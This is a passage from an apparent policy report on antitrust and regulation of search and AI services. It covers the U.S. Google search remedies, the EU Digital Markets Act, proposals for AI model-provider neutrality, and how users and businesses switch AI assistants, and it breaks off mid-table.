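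A study led by the economist Hunt Allcott, which Judge Mehta discussed, found that more than 38.7% of Bing's desktop searches over a year were for queries that people had entered fewer than 100 times. However, it estimated that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, the share of users who click on a given result, only from 23.5% to 24.8%, and change its market share by roughly 1%. Mehta thought the effect might be greater on phones, where Bing was much weaker, and for smaller search engines. Both are plausible, but the study did not measure either.

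Better software can also get more out of the same data. Google trained RankEmbed, a ranking model that handles language well, on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier models and got better results, especially for rare queries. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Abbott and Marar (2025) make a similar argument about generative AI as a whole, saying that developers can buy or collect the data they need. They point out that 16 laboratories had produced models better than GPT-4 by November 2024.

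That is good evidence about training a model. Google considered using search data for Gemini's initial training and decided the benefit did not justify the cost. But it is much weaker evidence about grounding, because even an excellent model has to look up facts such as a local pharmacy's opening hours.

The search company Brave supports the case for data sharing less well, since it began answering every query from its own index within about two years. Neeva, an AI-based search engine, answered 60% of queries itself within three years but later left the market because it could not get enough distribution. A company can evidently build an index without Google's help, but neither example shows that it can match Google on rare queries.

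### Who qualifies in the United States

In August 2024 Judge Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. These deals covered about half of all American queries and so gave Google data that rivals might otherwise have collected. Mehta ordered Google to share some of that data so that it would not keep the benefit of breaking the law. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement, and said that allowing the payments made data sharing more necessary.

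Google's violation did not involve chatbots, and no witness at the 2023 trial described them as a near-term threat to search engines. By the 2025 hearing on remedies, they had become the most likely source of competition. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. He thought only the chatbots' smaller indexes stopped them from challenging Google.

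Judge Mehta followed the Microsoft case, where the court ordered disclosure to makers of server software even though the violation concerned browsers and Java. He reasoned that a remedy may protect a new kind of competitor if its product does a similar job and could weaken the monopoly. Chatbots met that test because they answer many of the questions people used to ask a search engine.

A second opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, accompanied the final judgment. It covers AI products only if answering questions on a wide variety of topics is one of their main functions, which would exclude a program that just edits photographs. To become a "qualified competitor", a company must:

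1. meet data-security standards and accept regular security and privacy audits;
2. pose no risk to the national security of the United States;
3. show that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for general search or search text advertising.

The judge added "or with" so that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could qualify without running a conventional search engine. The federal and state governments that sued Google decide who qualifies, and each company must requalify every year. The governments had objected to the yearly requirement as red tape, but Google argued that without it a company might collect the data and then abandon its plans to compete.

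### What Google must hand over

The September opinion sorted the data largely by how directly it came from users' searches.

| Data | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of indexed pages, with duplicates marked, dates of Google's first and latest visits, spam scores and device type | Share once | Helps rivals decide which pages to crawl |
| Scores for a page's quality and popularity | Refused | Quality comes mostly from Google's engineering, and the evidence on popularity was thin |
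| Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about five billion people, places and things | Refused | Google built it mainly from other sources |
| Queries, locations, results shown, clicks and similar records behind two ranking systems, Glue and RankEmbed | Share at least twice, up to a limit | Comes directly from Google's larger number of users |
| Search data used to train Gemini models | Refused | Nobody proved that it made Gemini better than its rivals |
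| Advertising data | Refused | Includes advertisers' own records, with little evidence that sharing would help competition |

Google may charge only what it costs to supply the data. The index data is essentially an annotated list of web addresses, so a rival still has to visit the pages and process their contents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that Google had supplied comparable information to Yahoo Japan under a 2010 agreement. A single copy should help a new company get started, but it will not include pages published later.

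Building an index takes years, so Google must also syndicate its search results, which means answering queries passed on by competitors. The government asked for this to last ten years, but the judge ordered five. In the first year, a competitor may send Google at most 40% of its queries. The judge considered lowering the limit in equal steps, to 8% in the fifth year, but wanted technical advice before setting the schedule.

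Google can charge ordinary commercial rates for these results. Brave had warned that supplying them at cost would attract companies that merely rebrand them. It would also have undercut Brave and Microsoft, which sell search results too. The commercial price and falling limit are sensible responses to these concerns, which are similar to those raised by the cheap rental of telephone lines.

AI companies face two further restrictions. They can use syndicated content to answer users' questions but not to train language models, according to Badini (2025) in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. The judge also left out FastSearch, which produces quicker but less reliable results that Google uses mainly for grounding. Google sells access to FastSearch through its cloud service, but the government had not asked the court to stop Google from refusing to sell it to competitors. AI companies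 therefore have no guaranteed access to the version of Google's search that best suits their products.

### Supervision and the appeals

A five-member technical committee advises the governments that enforce the judgment. The federal government, the states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. The committee makes recommendations on many details the judge left open, including who qualifies, how often Google shares user data and how quickly the syndication limit falls.

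Competitors must submit confidential information, and Google wants to see some of it so that it can object to the committee's recommendations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May gave Google access to the information a recommendation relied on, but not to everything the committee had considered. Judge Mehta feared that competitors would otherwise hold back. Google can see an applicant's business plan only if it believes in good faith that it needs the plan to decide whether to object, and the court can settle disputes about this. Most of the judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years. The parties spent part of the first four months arguing about procedure.

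Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a stay, which would have suspended the data-sharing and syndication duties until the appeal was over. Judge Mehta refused the request as premature because nobody yet knew the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or who would receive the data. PPC Land (2026) describes Google's opening brief of 22 May, which challenges both the finding that it broke the law and the remedies. Google argues that the judge never measured how much of its success came from the illegal deals, and so could not tell whether the remedies were proportionate. Google already had about 80% of American queries in 2009, before the conduct at issue.

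Judge Mehta had answered that no precedent requires such a calculation. That seems right as a general rule, since nobody can say exactly how many queries Bing would have received without the deals, and a monopolist should not benefit from that uncertainty. Google's separate objection to including AI companies is stronger. The company argues that the Microsoft order helped products resembling those Microsoft had attacked, whereas nobody found that Google had shut out chatbots. If the appeals court agreed, it could exclude AI companies and leave Google's duties to search engines in place.

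The Justice Department and 38 state attorneys general have appealed too, seeking the payment ban and the sale of Chrome. The D.C. Circuit has not yet ruled on either appeal. Reply briefs were due in late October 2026, and the judges will probably hear argument in early 2027.

### The European decision

In Europe, Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper's search engine to give competing search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data. This duty applies without proof that Google obtained the data illegally. The European Commission found that several faults made Google's data offer ineffective, and issued a specification decision to correct them on 16 July 2026, the same day as the Android order.

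Chatbots with search functions now qualify to receive Google's search data. Google must share the same data it collects to improve its own search, anonymised through a multi-layered method. A formula sets the price, which the Commission calls fair. Before sharing, Google can check whether a recipient poses serious risks to cybersecurity or data protection. Sharing begins in January 2027.

The European duty covers paid as well as free search results, so it includes some of the advertising data that Judge Mehta refused to make Google share. It also has no six-year limit. In other respects it gives competitors less, because Article 6(11) doesn't require Google to share its record of which pages it crawls or to supply finished results. A company could learn from the European data that people preferred one hotel page to another, but it would need its own index, or someone else's, to answer questions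 about hotels nobody had searched for.

### Anonymising rare searches

Removing names does not make search records anonymous. In 2006 AOL published searches by about 650,000 users, replacing their names with numbers, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. Judge Mehta gave the example of someone in a small town who looks up a rare health condition. A neighbour might recognise that person from the query and the location alone.

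One common protection is a frequency threshold, which removes any query that too few people have entered. Take a log of 1,000 searches:

- 400 people searched for "weather tomorrow", 700 times in all.
- 150 people searched for "pharmacy open Sunday", 200 times in all.
- The other 100 searches were all different, each by a different person. One asked for a specialist in a rare disease near a named village.

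A threshold of 50 people protects the person with the rare disease, and the recipient still gets 900 of the 1,000 searches. But those searches contain only the first two of the 102 different queries, which are the two the recipient could most easily have learned from its own users.

Grouping similar queries can recover some of what is lost. If 60 of the rare searches asked for a doctor near some village, Google could replace them all with "doctor near a village in this county". The group would pass the threshold, and the recipient would learn what kind of page people chose, but not which page helped the person with the rare disease. Google could also add noise (small random changes that make individual records less certain).

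Privacy experts for both sides told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that such techniques could make sharing safe, though Google's expert said this only of "some data". The difficulty is keeping enough data to be useful. Google's privacy filters for its earlier European offer had removed 99% of queries, according to testimony the court cited. One witness said that search data without the long tail was "not terribly useful" to a competitor.

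Google has a commercial reason to filter out too much data, so it should not choose the threshold alone. The European decision prescribes the method and lets the Commission revise it, partly based on independent testing. Judge Mehta left the details to the American enforcers and their committee, which he required to include experts in privacy and data security. A sensible test would ask outside researchers to identify people in a sample of the data, then measure how much the same sample improved a small search engine's answers to rare queries.

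Even well-anonymised records become riskier as they spread, because a recipient could combine them with other information about the same people. Google (2025) argued in its brief on the final judgment that competitors must not be free to sell or share the data. This condition is reasonable, since a competitor can improve its own search without passing the records on.

### Copying instead of competing

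Google's click data records people's choices among results that Google had already selected and ranked. James Allan, Google's computer-science expert, testified that a competitor could use this data to train a language model to imitate Google's ranking, but he did not say the imitation would be as good. The judge had also withheld the quality and popularity scores that Allan thought would help a competitor reproduce other parts of the system. A company that relied only on Google's click data would also repeat Google's mistakes, because the data contains no clicks on good pages that Google never showed.

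The economist Kevin Murphy, another of Google's experts, raised the familiar objection that sharing discourages the owner from investing. He added that competitors could wait for the next delivery of data instead of doing their own research. The government's expert, Dr Chipty, accepted that some competitors might free-ride but expected most to invest, because a copy of Google would struggle to attract users. She also thought stronger rivals would push Google to improve.

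The judge reduced the risk by requiring only one delivery of index data and limiting the number of deliveries of user data. He also thought Google could not neglect search while it was competing in AI and still earned most of its money from search advertising. This reasoning is persuasive for an order that shares records of behaviour but keeps the ranking software secret. The European duty is more concerning because it continues indefinitely, although a price that covers part of Google's costs could preserve some of the incentive.

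### Help for companies that are already strong

OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini, according to the findings of fact in Mehta's *United States v. Google LLC* (2025). Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini about 140 million. Google asks why a court should make it help the leader in a market that Google never monopolised.

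Judge Mehta reasoned that the order is meant to restore competition in search, where OpenAI was still weak. He found no proof that Google's larger stock of search data made Gemini better than other chatbots, so he refused to make Google share the data used to train it. The distinction between search and chatbots is sound, but it will be hard to maintain because better search also makes a chatbot better at other tasks. Large AI companies may benefit more than small search engines, even if each record is worth less to them, because they have the engineers and computers to process the data. A lower price or earlier access for small companies would address this advantage without excluding the firms most likely to challenge Google.

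Gemini has since grown quickly. *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), from the advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, puts Gemini's share of consumer chatbot use at nearly 30% and its monthly users at 950 million, compared with ChatGPT's 1 billion. It argues that Google is using the profits and data from its search monopoly to win the AI market, for instance by paying Samsung to make Gemini the default assistant on Samsung phones. The group wants the appeals court to ban such payments and order Google to sell Chrome.

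These figures weaken Google's complaint about helping a dominant OpenAI, but they do not show that data sharing has failed. About 14 of the 20 months of growth came before the judgment took effect, and the committee's procedures were still in dispute in May 2026. The growth is more relevant to Google's payments for default placement, which the judge allowed but said he might reconsider if competition did not recover. But people may have chosen Gemini because it improved, not because it was the default. Comparing Gemini's growth on phones where Google pays for the default with its growth on devices where users have to seek it out would help to separate the two explanations.

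## Should access duties extend to AI model providers?

The orders against Google and Meta help companies such as OpenAI reach users and improve their products, but none of them requires OpenAI to give others access to anything of its own. Many software companies build on models they rent from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which now also sell competing products. A customer has little legal protection if its provider raises the price, slows the service or withdraws it. The Digital Markets Act is the most likely source of such protection, although lawmakers drafted it before AI chatbots reached the mass market.

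### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The Act covers ten kinds of core platform service, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Generative AI is not on the list. A company that offers a listed service becomes a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, if businesses depend on the service to reach end users, and if its position is entrenched and durable. The Act presumes all this when a company has:

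1. EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states;
2. at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU;
3. that many users in each of the last three financial years.

A company can rebut the presumption. The European Commission accepted rebuttals for Gmail and Outlook.com because email runs on open standards and neither service was an important gateway for businesses. The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds, after a market investigation. If the company's position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, the Commission can impose only some of the duties, including the interoperability duty behind the Android order but not the duty to share search data.

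OpenAI and Anthropic are both worth far more than €75 billion. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million European users for ChatGPT's search function, over three times the threshold of 45 million end users. But OpenAI launched that function as a full product only in late 2024, so it has probably not met the three-year condition. Anthropic sells largely to businesses and would have more trouble reaching the user threshold.

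### Virtual assistant or search engine

The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to questions or tasks by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. ChatGPT fits this definition when it books a table through a restaurant's reservation system, but fits badly when it explains a poem, because the answer comes from its own model rather than another service. The method of counting business users has the same difficulty, because it counts developers who make their products usable through the assistant. An assistant that answers everything itself therefore has few business users, even if many people use it.

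The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format. ChatGPT does this whenever it searches the web. The Commission already treats chatbots with search functions as search engines when their providers request Google's data. If OpenAI accepted the data on that basis, it would find it hard to deny that it runs a search engine.

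A third possibility concerns the API that developers pay for, which resembles a cloud service. Each label would bring a different main duty.

| Listed service | Why an AI service might fit | Why it might not | Main consequence for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant | It can carry out tasks in other companies' services | Many answers involve no other service | Other companies could use the same features as the provider's own services, free of charge |
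| Search engine | It can search the whole web | Many conversations involve no search | Rival search engines could obtain its query and click data |
| Cloud computing | Developers rent it over the internet | They buy a model's answers, not general computing capacity | General duties on data and switching, but none on interoperability |

A rival would not get the model's code or weights under any of these labels. If the Commission listed ChatGPT as a virtual assistant and OpenAI let its own shopping service place a payment button in the chat, a competing shopping service could ask for the same button. If the Commission listed ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI would have to share search data with rivals, and the provision does not bar Google from asking for it. A software company that rents OpenAI's models through the API would gain little in either case.

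### The 2026 review

In August 2025, the European Commission asked for views on AI as part of its first review of the Digital Markets Act. It sorted the replies into three groups. Many respondents wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules, especially those on operating systems and search data. A large number wanted to extend the Act, for instance by adding AI models and chatbots to the services it covers, and some suggested duties to transfer chat histories or even model parameters. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers, warned that the sector was young and already competitive.

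The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) concluded that the Digital Markets Act did not need amending. The Commission did not add generative AI to the Act's list of core platform services, but it promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, which are already on the list. It had not yet designated any virtual assistant, and no company had notified it of one that met the thresholds. The Commission also said it would consider a market investigation under Article 19, which could lead to a proposal to add AI services as a new category.

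Existing duties already reach AI inside products on the list. Microsoft, for example, changed the Copilot key on Windows keyboards so users can set it to open another company's AI service. These duties help assistants that depend on a gatekeeper's product, but not companies that depend on a model provider.

Testing the existing categories first makes sense because adding a new one would take years. An Article 19 investigation can last 18 months, and Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on new legislation. The original Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in December 2020 to the first gatekeepers' compliance deadline in March 2024. But the Commission may choose whichever existing category fits ChatGPT best, even if that category's duties do not address the problem.

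### The cloud investigations

In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the EU's two largest cloud services, should be designated as gatekeepers even though neither met the numerical thresholds. Counting end users, as the thresholds do, suits consumer apps better than services whose customers are mostly businesses. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gave other grounds for designating them, including lock-in, high switching costs and long-held leading positions. It also called the companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement".

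The Commission confirmed the designations of AWS and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers in December 2026. Kitson (2026), in *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA*, reports that the companies have six months to comply. According to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*, the Commission found that proprietary technical features made it hard for customers to change provider, and that large investments in AI increased their dependence.

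The interoperability duties do not yet apply to cloud services. The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the Commission was checking whether extending them would help customers use several providers at once. A third investigation is examining this and should report by May 2027. Until then, a start-up that rents computing power from AWS gets only the Digital Markets Act's general protections, and these designations do not protect one that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

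The cloud cases show that the Commission can designate a service below the thresholds in about a year. They are an imperfect precedent for model providers, because Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services and AWS has been on the market since 2006. The Commission would find it harder to prove that a model provider is entrenched when the market leader has recently changed, though it could use the provision for companies that will foreseeably become entrenched.

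### ChatGPT's designation under a different law

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on illegal content and the wider risks of online services. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks from the service, such as harm to elections or children's well-being. It must also pay for independent audits, publish a record of its advertisements and give approved researchers data for studying these risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the duties to apply from January 2027.

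None of this gives competitors or business customers a right of access. A rival that wants to build a better search engine cannot demand the data that a researcher can use to investigate how ChatGPT chooses its news sources. OpenAI also does not have to keep supplying a developer who pays for its API.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that the search engine designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the risk assessment might still have to include the chat function as a related system. They write that a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched", although OpenAI would have to meet a more demanding test. The Commission had announced no such step by early December, but Ribera said more investigations of AI and cloud services would follow under both the Digital Markets Act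 and ordinary competition law.

### When the supplier is also a competitor

In the United States, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) argue in *AI Neutrality* that model providers should have to treat their customers equally, as net neutrality rules required of broadband companies. They are concerned that a provider can favour its own applications, or those of companies it has invested in, through price, speed or access. Others, including Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, have called for related duties on AI companies.

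Their main example is Windsurf, an AI coding tool. Its default model came from Anthropic, which also sells a competing tool, Claude Code. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose API access to the Claude 3 Sonnet models within five days. Some frustrated users moved to competing tools.

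Anthropic said it was prioritizing lasting partnerships while its capacity was limited. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan added that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic also had a reason to weaken a competitor of Claude Code. That may have played a part, but Cursor, the largest independent coding tool, remained an Anthropic customer. The OpenAI connection therefore explains the decision better than a general policy of excluding rival tools.

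OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and its default model was based on Claude. The case shows that a provider can disrupt a customer's business almost overnight, but also that the customer can keep operating with other providers' models, at least when it has already connected to several.

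In January 2026 Anthropic restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan see this as an abuse of a gatekeeper's position, because Anthropic blocked a customer of its customer. But xAI was a direct competitor with its own models, so the restriction probably had little effect on its ability to compete. Cursor may be at greater risk, because it could lose large clients if their access to Claude depends on their relations with Anthropic.

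OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, a legal AI company that uses OpenAI's models among others. This gives OpenAI a reason to serve Harvey better than competing legal tools, but Ramzanali and Rajan give no evidence that it has done so. They do cite a case of discrimination in the supply of computing power, one layer below the models. A Federal Trade Commission investigation found that a cloud company had put a start-up behind a large AI partner in the queue for advanced chips.

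### What a neutrality law would require

Ramzanali and Rajan include a draft statute. Its general rule forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability, usage limits or access to new versions. This wording comes from the American law that governed telephone companies. A provider could still sell a faster service at a higher price if it offered that service on fair terms. The draft adds specific bans on:

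- giving affiliated companies priority when computing power is scarce;
- charging customers for switching models or using several at once;
- using a customer's confidential business information to compete with it;
- bundling a model with any product that is not needed to provide it.

Providers would also have to publish their prices, their rules on refusing service and their policies on quality. They could refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries. Ramzanali and Rajan also want exceptions for fraud and security risks, but the draft states only that the law does not require providers to protect against them. Congress would need to state that a provider may refuse a customer because of these risks.

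Equal pricing is the hardest form of equal treatment to enforce. Suppose the developer of an independent coding tool pays a model provider $12 a month per user and has $6 of other costs. The provider sells its own coding tool with the same other costs, but running the model costs it only $5. The provider could charge $15 and make $4, while the developer would lose $3 at that price. Requiring the provider to charge itself $12 as well would change little, since the money would only move between its own accounts. A regulator would have to stop the provider from selling its tool below $18, and customers would then pay more, at least at first. BT's creation of Openreach as a separate division dealt with a similar problem.

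Speed is easier to check, because an inspector could send identical requests from the provider's own application and from outside accounts, then compare the delays and error rates. But the provider could also give its own developers a new model weeks early, and no test of the public API would reveal that.

The definition of a provider is too broad. It sets no minimum company size and covers AI components that use statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which could include a small company's spam filter. Hovenkamp objected that an earlier bill would burden ordinary competitive products, and that objection applies even more strongly here. A threshold based on revenue or market share would solve much of this problem.

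Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a statute to lawsuits against one provider at a time or regulation by the Federal Trade Commission, which they expect companies to challenge in court. Existing antitrust law would probably not have helped Windsurf. Anthropic gave up revenue when it stopped supplying an existing customer, as in *Aspen Skiing*, but a court would have been unlikely to find a monopoly because Anthropic's share of the model market was too low. In Europe, the *Android Auto* test fits a model API very well because the provider built the API for others to use. But that test also applies only to dominant companies, and under the Commission's guidance, dominance is unlikely below a 40% market share.

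### How much competition there is

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, opposes early intervention, as does the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group. They argue that companies already compete hard to build better models, that partnerships are an efficient way for developers to get money and computing power, and that early rules would not work as intended.

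The leading provider has changed. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about half. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so independent figures would be better evidence, but the change is too large to dismiss.

The market stayed concentrated as businesses moved their spending from one large provider to another. A common measure of concentration adds the squares of the percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The 2025 shares give about 2,830, well above the 1,800 at which the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. OpenAI's half of the market in 2023 would have contributed 2,500 on its own. In AI coding, the top three providers had 86% of the market.

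Consumer use has also shifted, as Gemini's rapid growth since early 2025 shows, but a few large companies still account for most use. The three companies that led the API market in 2025 also make the strongest public models at the end of 2026.

Prices are better evidence for the critics' view. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens, or word fragments, between November 2022 and October 2024. A provider with secure market power would have had little reason to pass on so much of its savings. But this figure tracks the price of a fixed level of quality, and a coding company whose customers expect the newest model cannot avoid a high price by offering them a two-year-old one.

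Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what providers can do to their customers. The best ones are now some months behind the best closed models. A business that lost its provider could fall back on a slightly weaker open-weight model, which no company could switch off once the business had a copy. That would be enough for many tasks, such as sorting customer emails. Shares of API spending understate how much businesses use these models, because a company that runs one on its own computers pays no API fee. Some licences, however, restrict what users may do with the models.

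Many customers already use more than one provider. Windsurf and Harvey offer several models, and many of the consumers in Zou's survey split their tasks between platforms. Using several providers makes it easier to leave one, but someone who uses one model for images and another for code still depends on both. A more informative measure would be the share of business customers that could replace their main model within a month without losing many of their own users.

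Ramzanali and Rajan reply that when the leading provider changes often, the result can be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers for a few months. They add that a short lead could become permanent if models learned to improve themselves. The first concern is serious for small companies, which may not survive until the next change of leader. However, a brief technical lead gives a provider much less power if the second-best model is nearly as good. Their argument is strongest in coding, where customers notice small differences in quality and the main providers also sell their own tools.

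The evidence on partnerships is also mixed. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, and this kind of support helped it overtake OpenAI in business spending, so a ban on such deals might have protected OpenAI's lead. But when chips are scarce, the deals also give cloud companies a reason to favour the model providers they have invested in. A neutrality rule would permit the investment but forbid the favouritism. It would need to make an allowance for partners that had paid in advance for guaranteed capacity, since their position differs from that of customers who buy as needed.

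### Whether access would discourage investment

A leading model costs a great deal to train before it earns anything, and a better model may replace it within months. The objection that forced sharing discourages investment therefore matters here too. Grajek and Röller's telephone study partly supports that objection.

The effect of access duties on investment depends mainly on whether the law controls prices. Suppose a provider spends 100 on a model and expects to earn 90 from API customers and 30 from its own applications, including 10 from favouring those applications. A neutrality rule would remove the 10, but the provider would still earn 110 and would build the model. If a regulator also cut API prices enough to reduce API revenue to 20, the provider would earn only 40 and would not build it.

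Neutrality thus threatens investment much less than a duty to supply at cost. It could still stop a barely worthwhile project, such as one costing 115 in this example. But a start-up that fears losing its model at five days' notice also has reason to invest less in its product. About half of the companies in two recent groups at the start-up programme Y Combinator were building AI applications, most of them on other companies' models. AT&T's free patent licences likewise led to more invention by small outside firms, though mostly in industries that Bell did not control.

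Ramzanali and Rajan call neutrality "a proven way to limit the powers of a gatekeeper", but American neutrality rules for broadband have not lasted. The FCC adopted net neutrality in 2015, repealed it in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and a court struck it down in January 2025. AI also differs from broadband. Few households can choose among many broadband companies, whereas a developer can send each request to a different model. Broadband companies handle most data in much the same way, but one request to a model may need a thousand times as much computing as another. Enforcing equal treatment would therefore require more judgement from an AI regulator.

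The transparency rules could weaken competition. Large customers often win private discounts because a provider wants to take business from a rival. If all prices were public, three leading providers could see each other's discounts at once and would have less reason to offer them. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete suppliers actually charged, and average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. Providers could instead report their discounts confidentially to a regulator, which would look for unjustified differences.

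Equal access to new versions may also conflict with safety. A provider may want to give a few trusted organisations a model that is good at finding security flaws before selling it widely. The draft's general rule would let a rejected customer argue that it was similarly situated to one of those organisations. A regulator could accept early access for safety reasons if the provider published its criteria and also applied them to its own commercial teams.

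The market evidence supports a narrow law for the largest providers, but not yet a general duty to supply everyone or rules on the price of access. The law should bar these providers from using customers' confidential information to build competing products and from punishing customers for using another model. It should also require them to give a reason and reasonable notice before ending a business customer's access, except in cases of fraud, security risks or unlawful use. With a 90-day notice period, Anthropic could still have refused to supply a company owned by OpenAI, but Windsurf would have had 90 days instead of five to move its users to another model.

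## What would make it easy to switch AI services?

Ninety days' notice helps a customer only if the move takes less than 90 days. How long it takes depends on what the customer has built up with the old provider. A person who uses an assistant at home leaves behind conversations, memories, custom instructions and connections to mail or files. A company leaves behind prompts tuned to one model, connections to its own software, and sometimes a model it has trained further on its own examples.

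### What a person can take along

Conversations are the easiest part to export. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP file with the conversations in JSON, a structured text format that most programs can read, and a viewer for searching them. The file can take up to seven days to arrive, and a download link requested through the settings expires after 24 hours. Members of Business and Enterprise workspaces have no export button and must ask the workspace's owner.

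Moving the conversations into another account is harder, even from one ChatGPT account to another. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that a user can upload the exported file to a new chat, where ChatGPT can refer to it. The old conversations do not appear in the new account's chat list, and memories and custom instructions do not transfer.

Gemini goes further by accepting exports of up to 5 GB each from ChatGPT and Claude and listing the old chats beside the new ones, where the user can continue them. But according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, as of April 2026 the feature was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where people have a strong legal right to export their data. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting the feature in November. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech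 and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta also imports chat files.

Memories are short notes that an assistant keeps about its user and consults in later chats. Google and Anthropic both use a workaround to import them. The new service supplies a prompt for getting the old assistant to list everything it remembers, and the user pastes the answer into the new service. This needs no cooperation from the old provider, but the user has to trust the old model to give a full and accurate list. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

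Custom instructions are text that the user wrote, so copying them takes a minute. In *換AI不用重教一次！*, a guide in the Taiwanese magazine Business Next, 蘇 (2026) tested moving between Claude and ChatGPT in both directions. Memories, preferences and Skills (folders of instructions that teach an assistant a particular task) could be moved, but full conversation histories could not. According to the guide, the file that users download from Claude's export email contains only links, so they have to open it, copy a web address and download the conversations separately.

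Connections to mail and files do not transfer to a new assistant, because the mail company gave permission only to the old one. Reconnecting takes a few minutes per account. The law should leave this step in place, because users should decide again whether another company may read their mail.

### Notes the user never wrote

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. About half contained psychological insights about the user, and 84% were directly grounded in what the user had told it.

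That works out at about 26 memories per person. At a minute each, a user could repeat them all to a new assistant in less than half an hour, which is a small obstacle to switching. The estimate is too low for someone whose assistant can also search years of conversations. It also assumes that users know what the assistant has saved. Someone who has never seen the note "gets anxious before presentations" cannot repeat it to a new assistant, although it may be why the old one's advice seemed so good.

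How easily users can move their stored preferences to another AI service depends partly on the format. Any assistant can read preferences written as sentences, but some personalisation systems store them as numbers learned for one particular model. *Don't Start Over* (2026) explains that these numbers become unusable when the model changes, unless someone trains a converter between the old model and the new one. A provider that used this method could therefore hand over every stored preference in a form that doesn't work with any other service.

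### What a business has to rebuild

Businesses already have practice changing models because providers regularly withdraw old ones. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, puts this cycle at roughly 12 months.

*When the Model Retires* (2026) measured how much code open-source developers changed after such withdrawals, using file-level data on 3,931 migrations. The median change was 2 files and 6 lines for applications that only sent prompts, 5 files and 63 lines for agents, and 7 files and 155 lines for applications that searched stored documents. It was 14 files and 693 lines for applications with fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on its own examples, because the extra training does not carry over to a new base model.

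These figures probably understate how much work it takes to leave a provider, because developers whose model is discontinued can often choose a newer one from the same company. The number of changed lines also doesn't include the hours spent checking answers. But the figures do show that most applications are simple, since about 78% only sent prompts and just 2% used fine-tuning.

A larger application shows which parts of switching take the most time. Suppose a retailer's customer-service assistant uses 12 prompts, three connected tools, 200,000 stored passages from product manuals and one model fine-tuned to sort complaints. The numbers of days below are illustrative.

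| Step | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect 300 real questions with answers that staff accept, to use as a test | 5 |
| 2 | Change the API calls, access keys and error handling | 1 |
| 3 | Reconnect the order, refund and delivery tools | 2 |
| 4 | Recompute the embeddings and check that search still finds the right passages | 2 |
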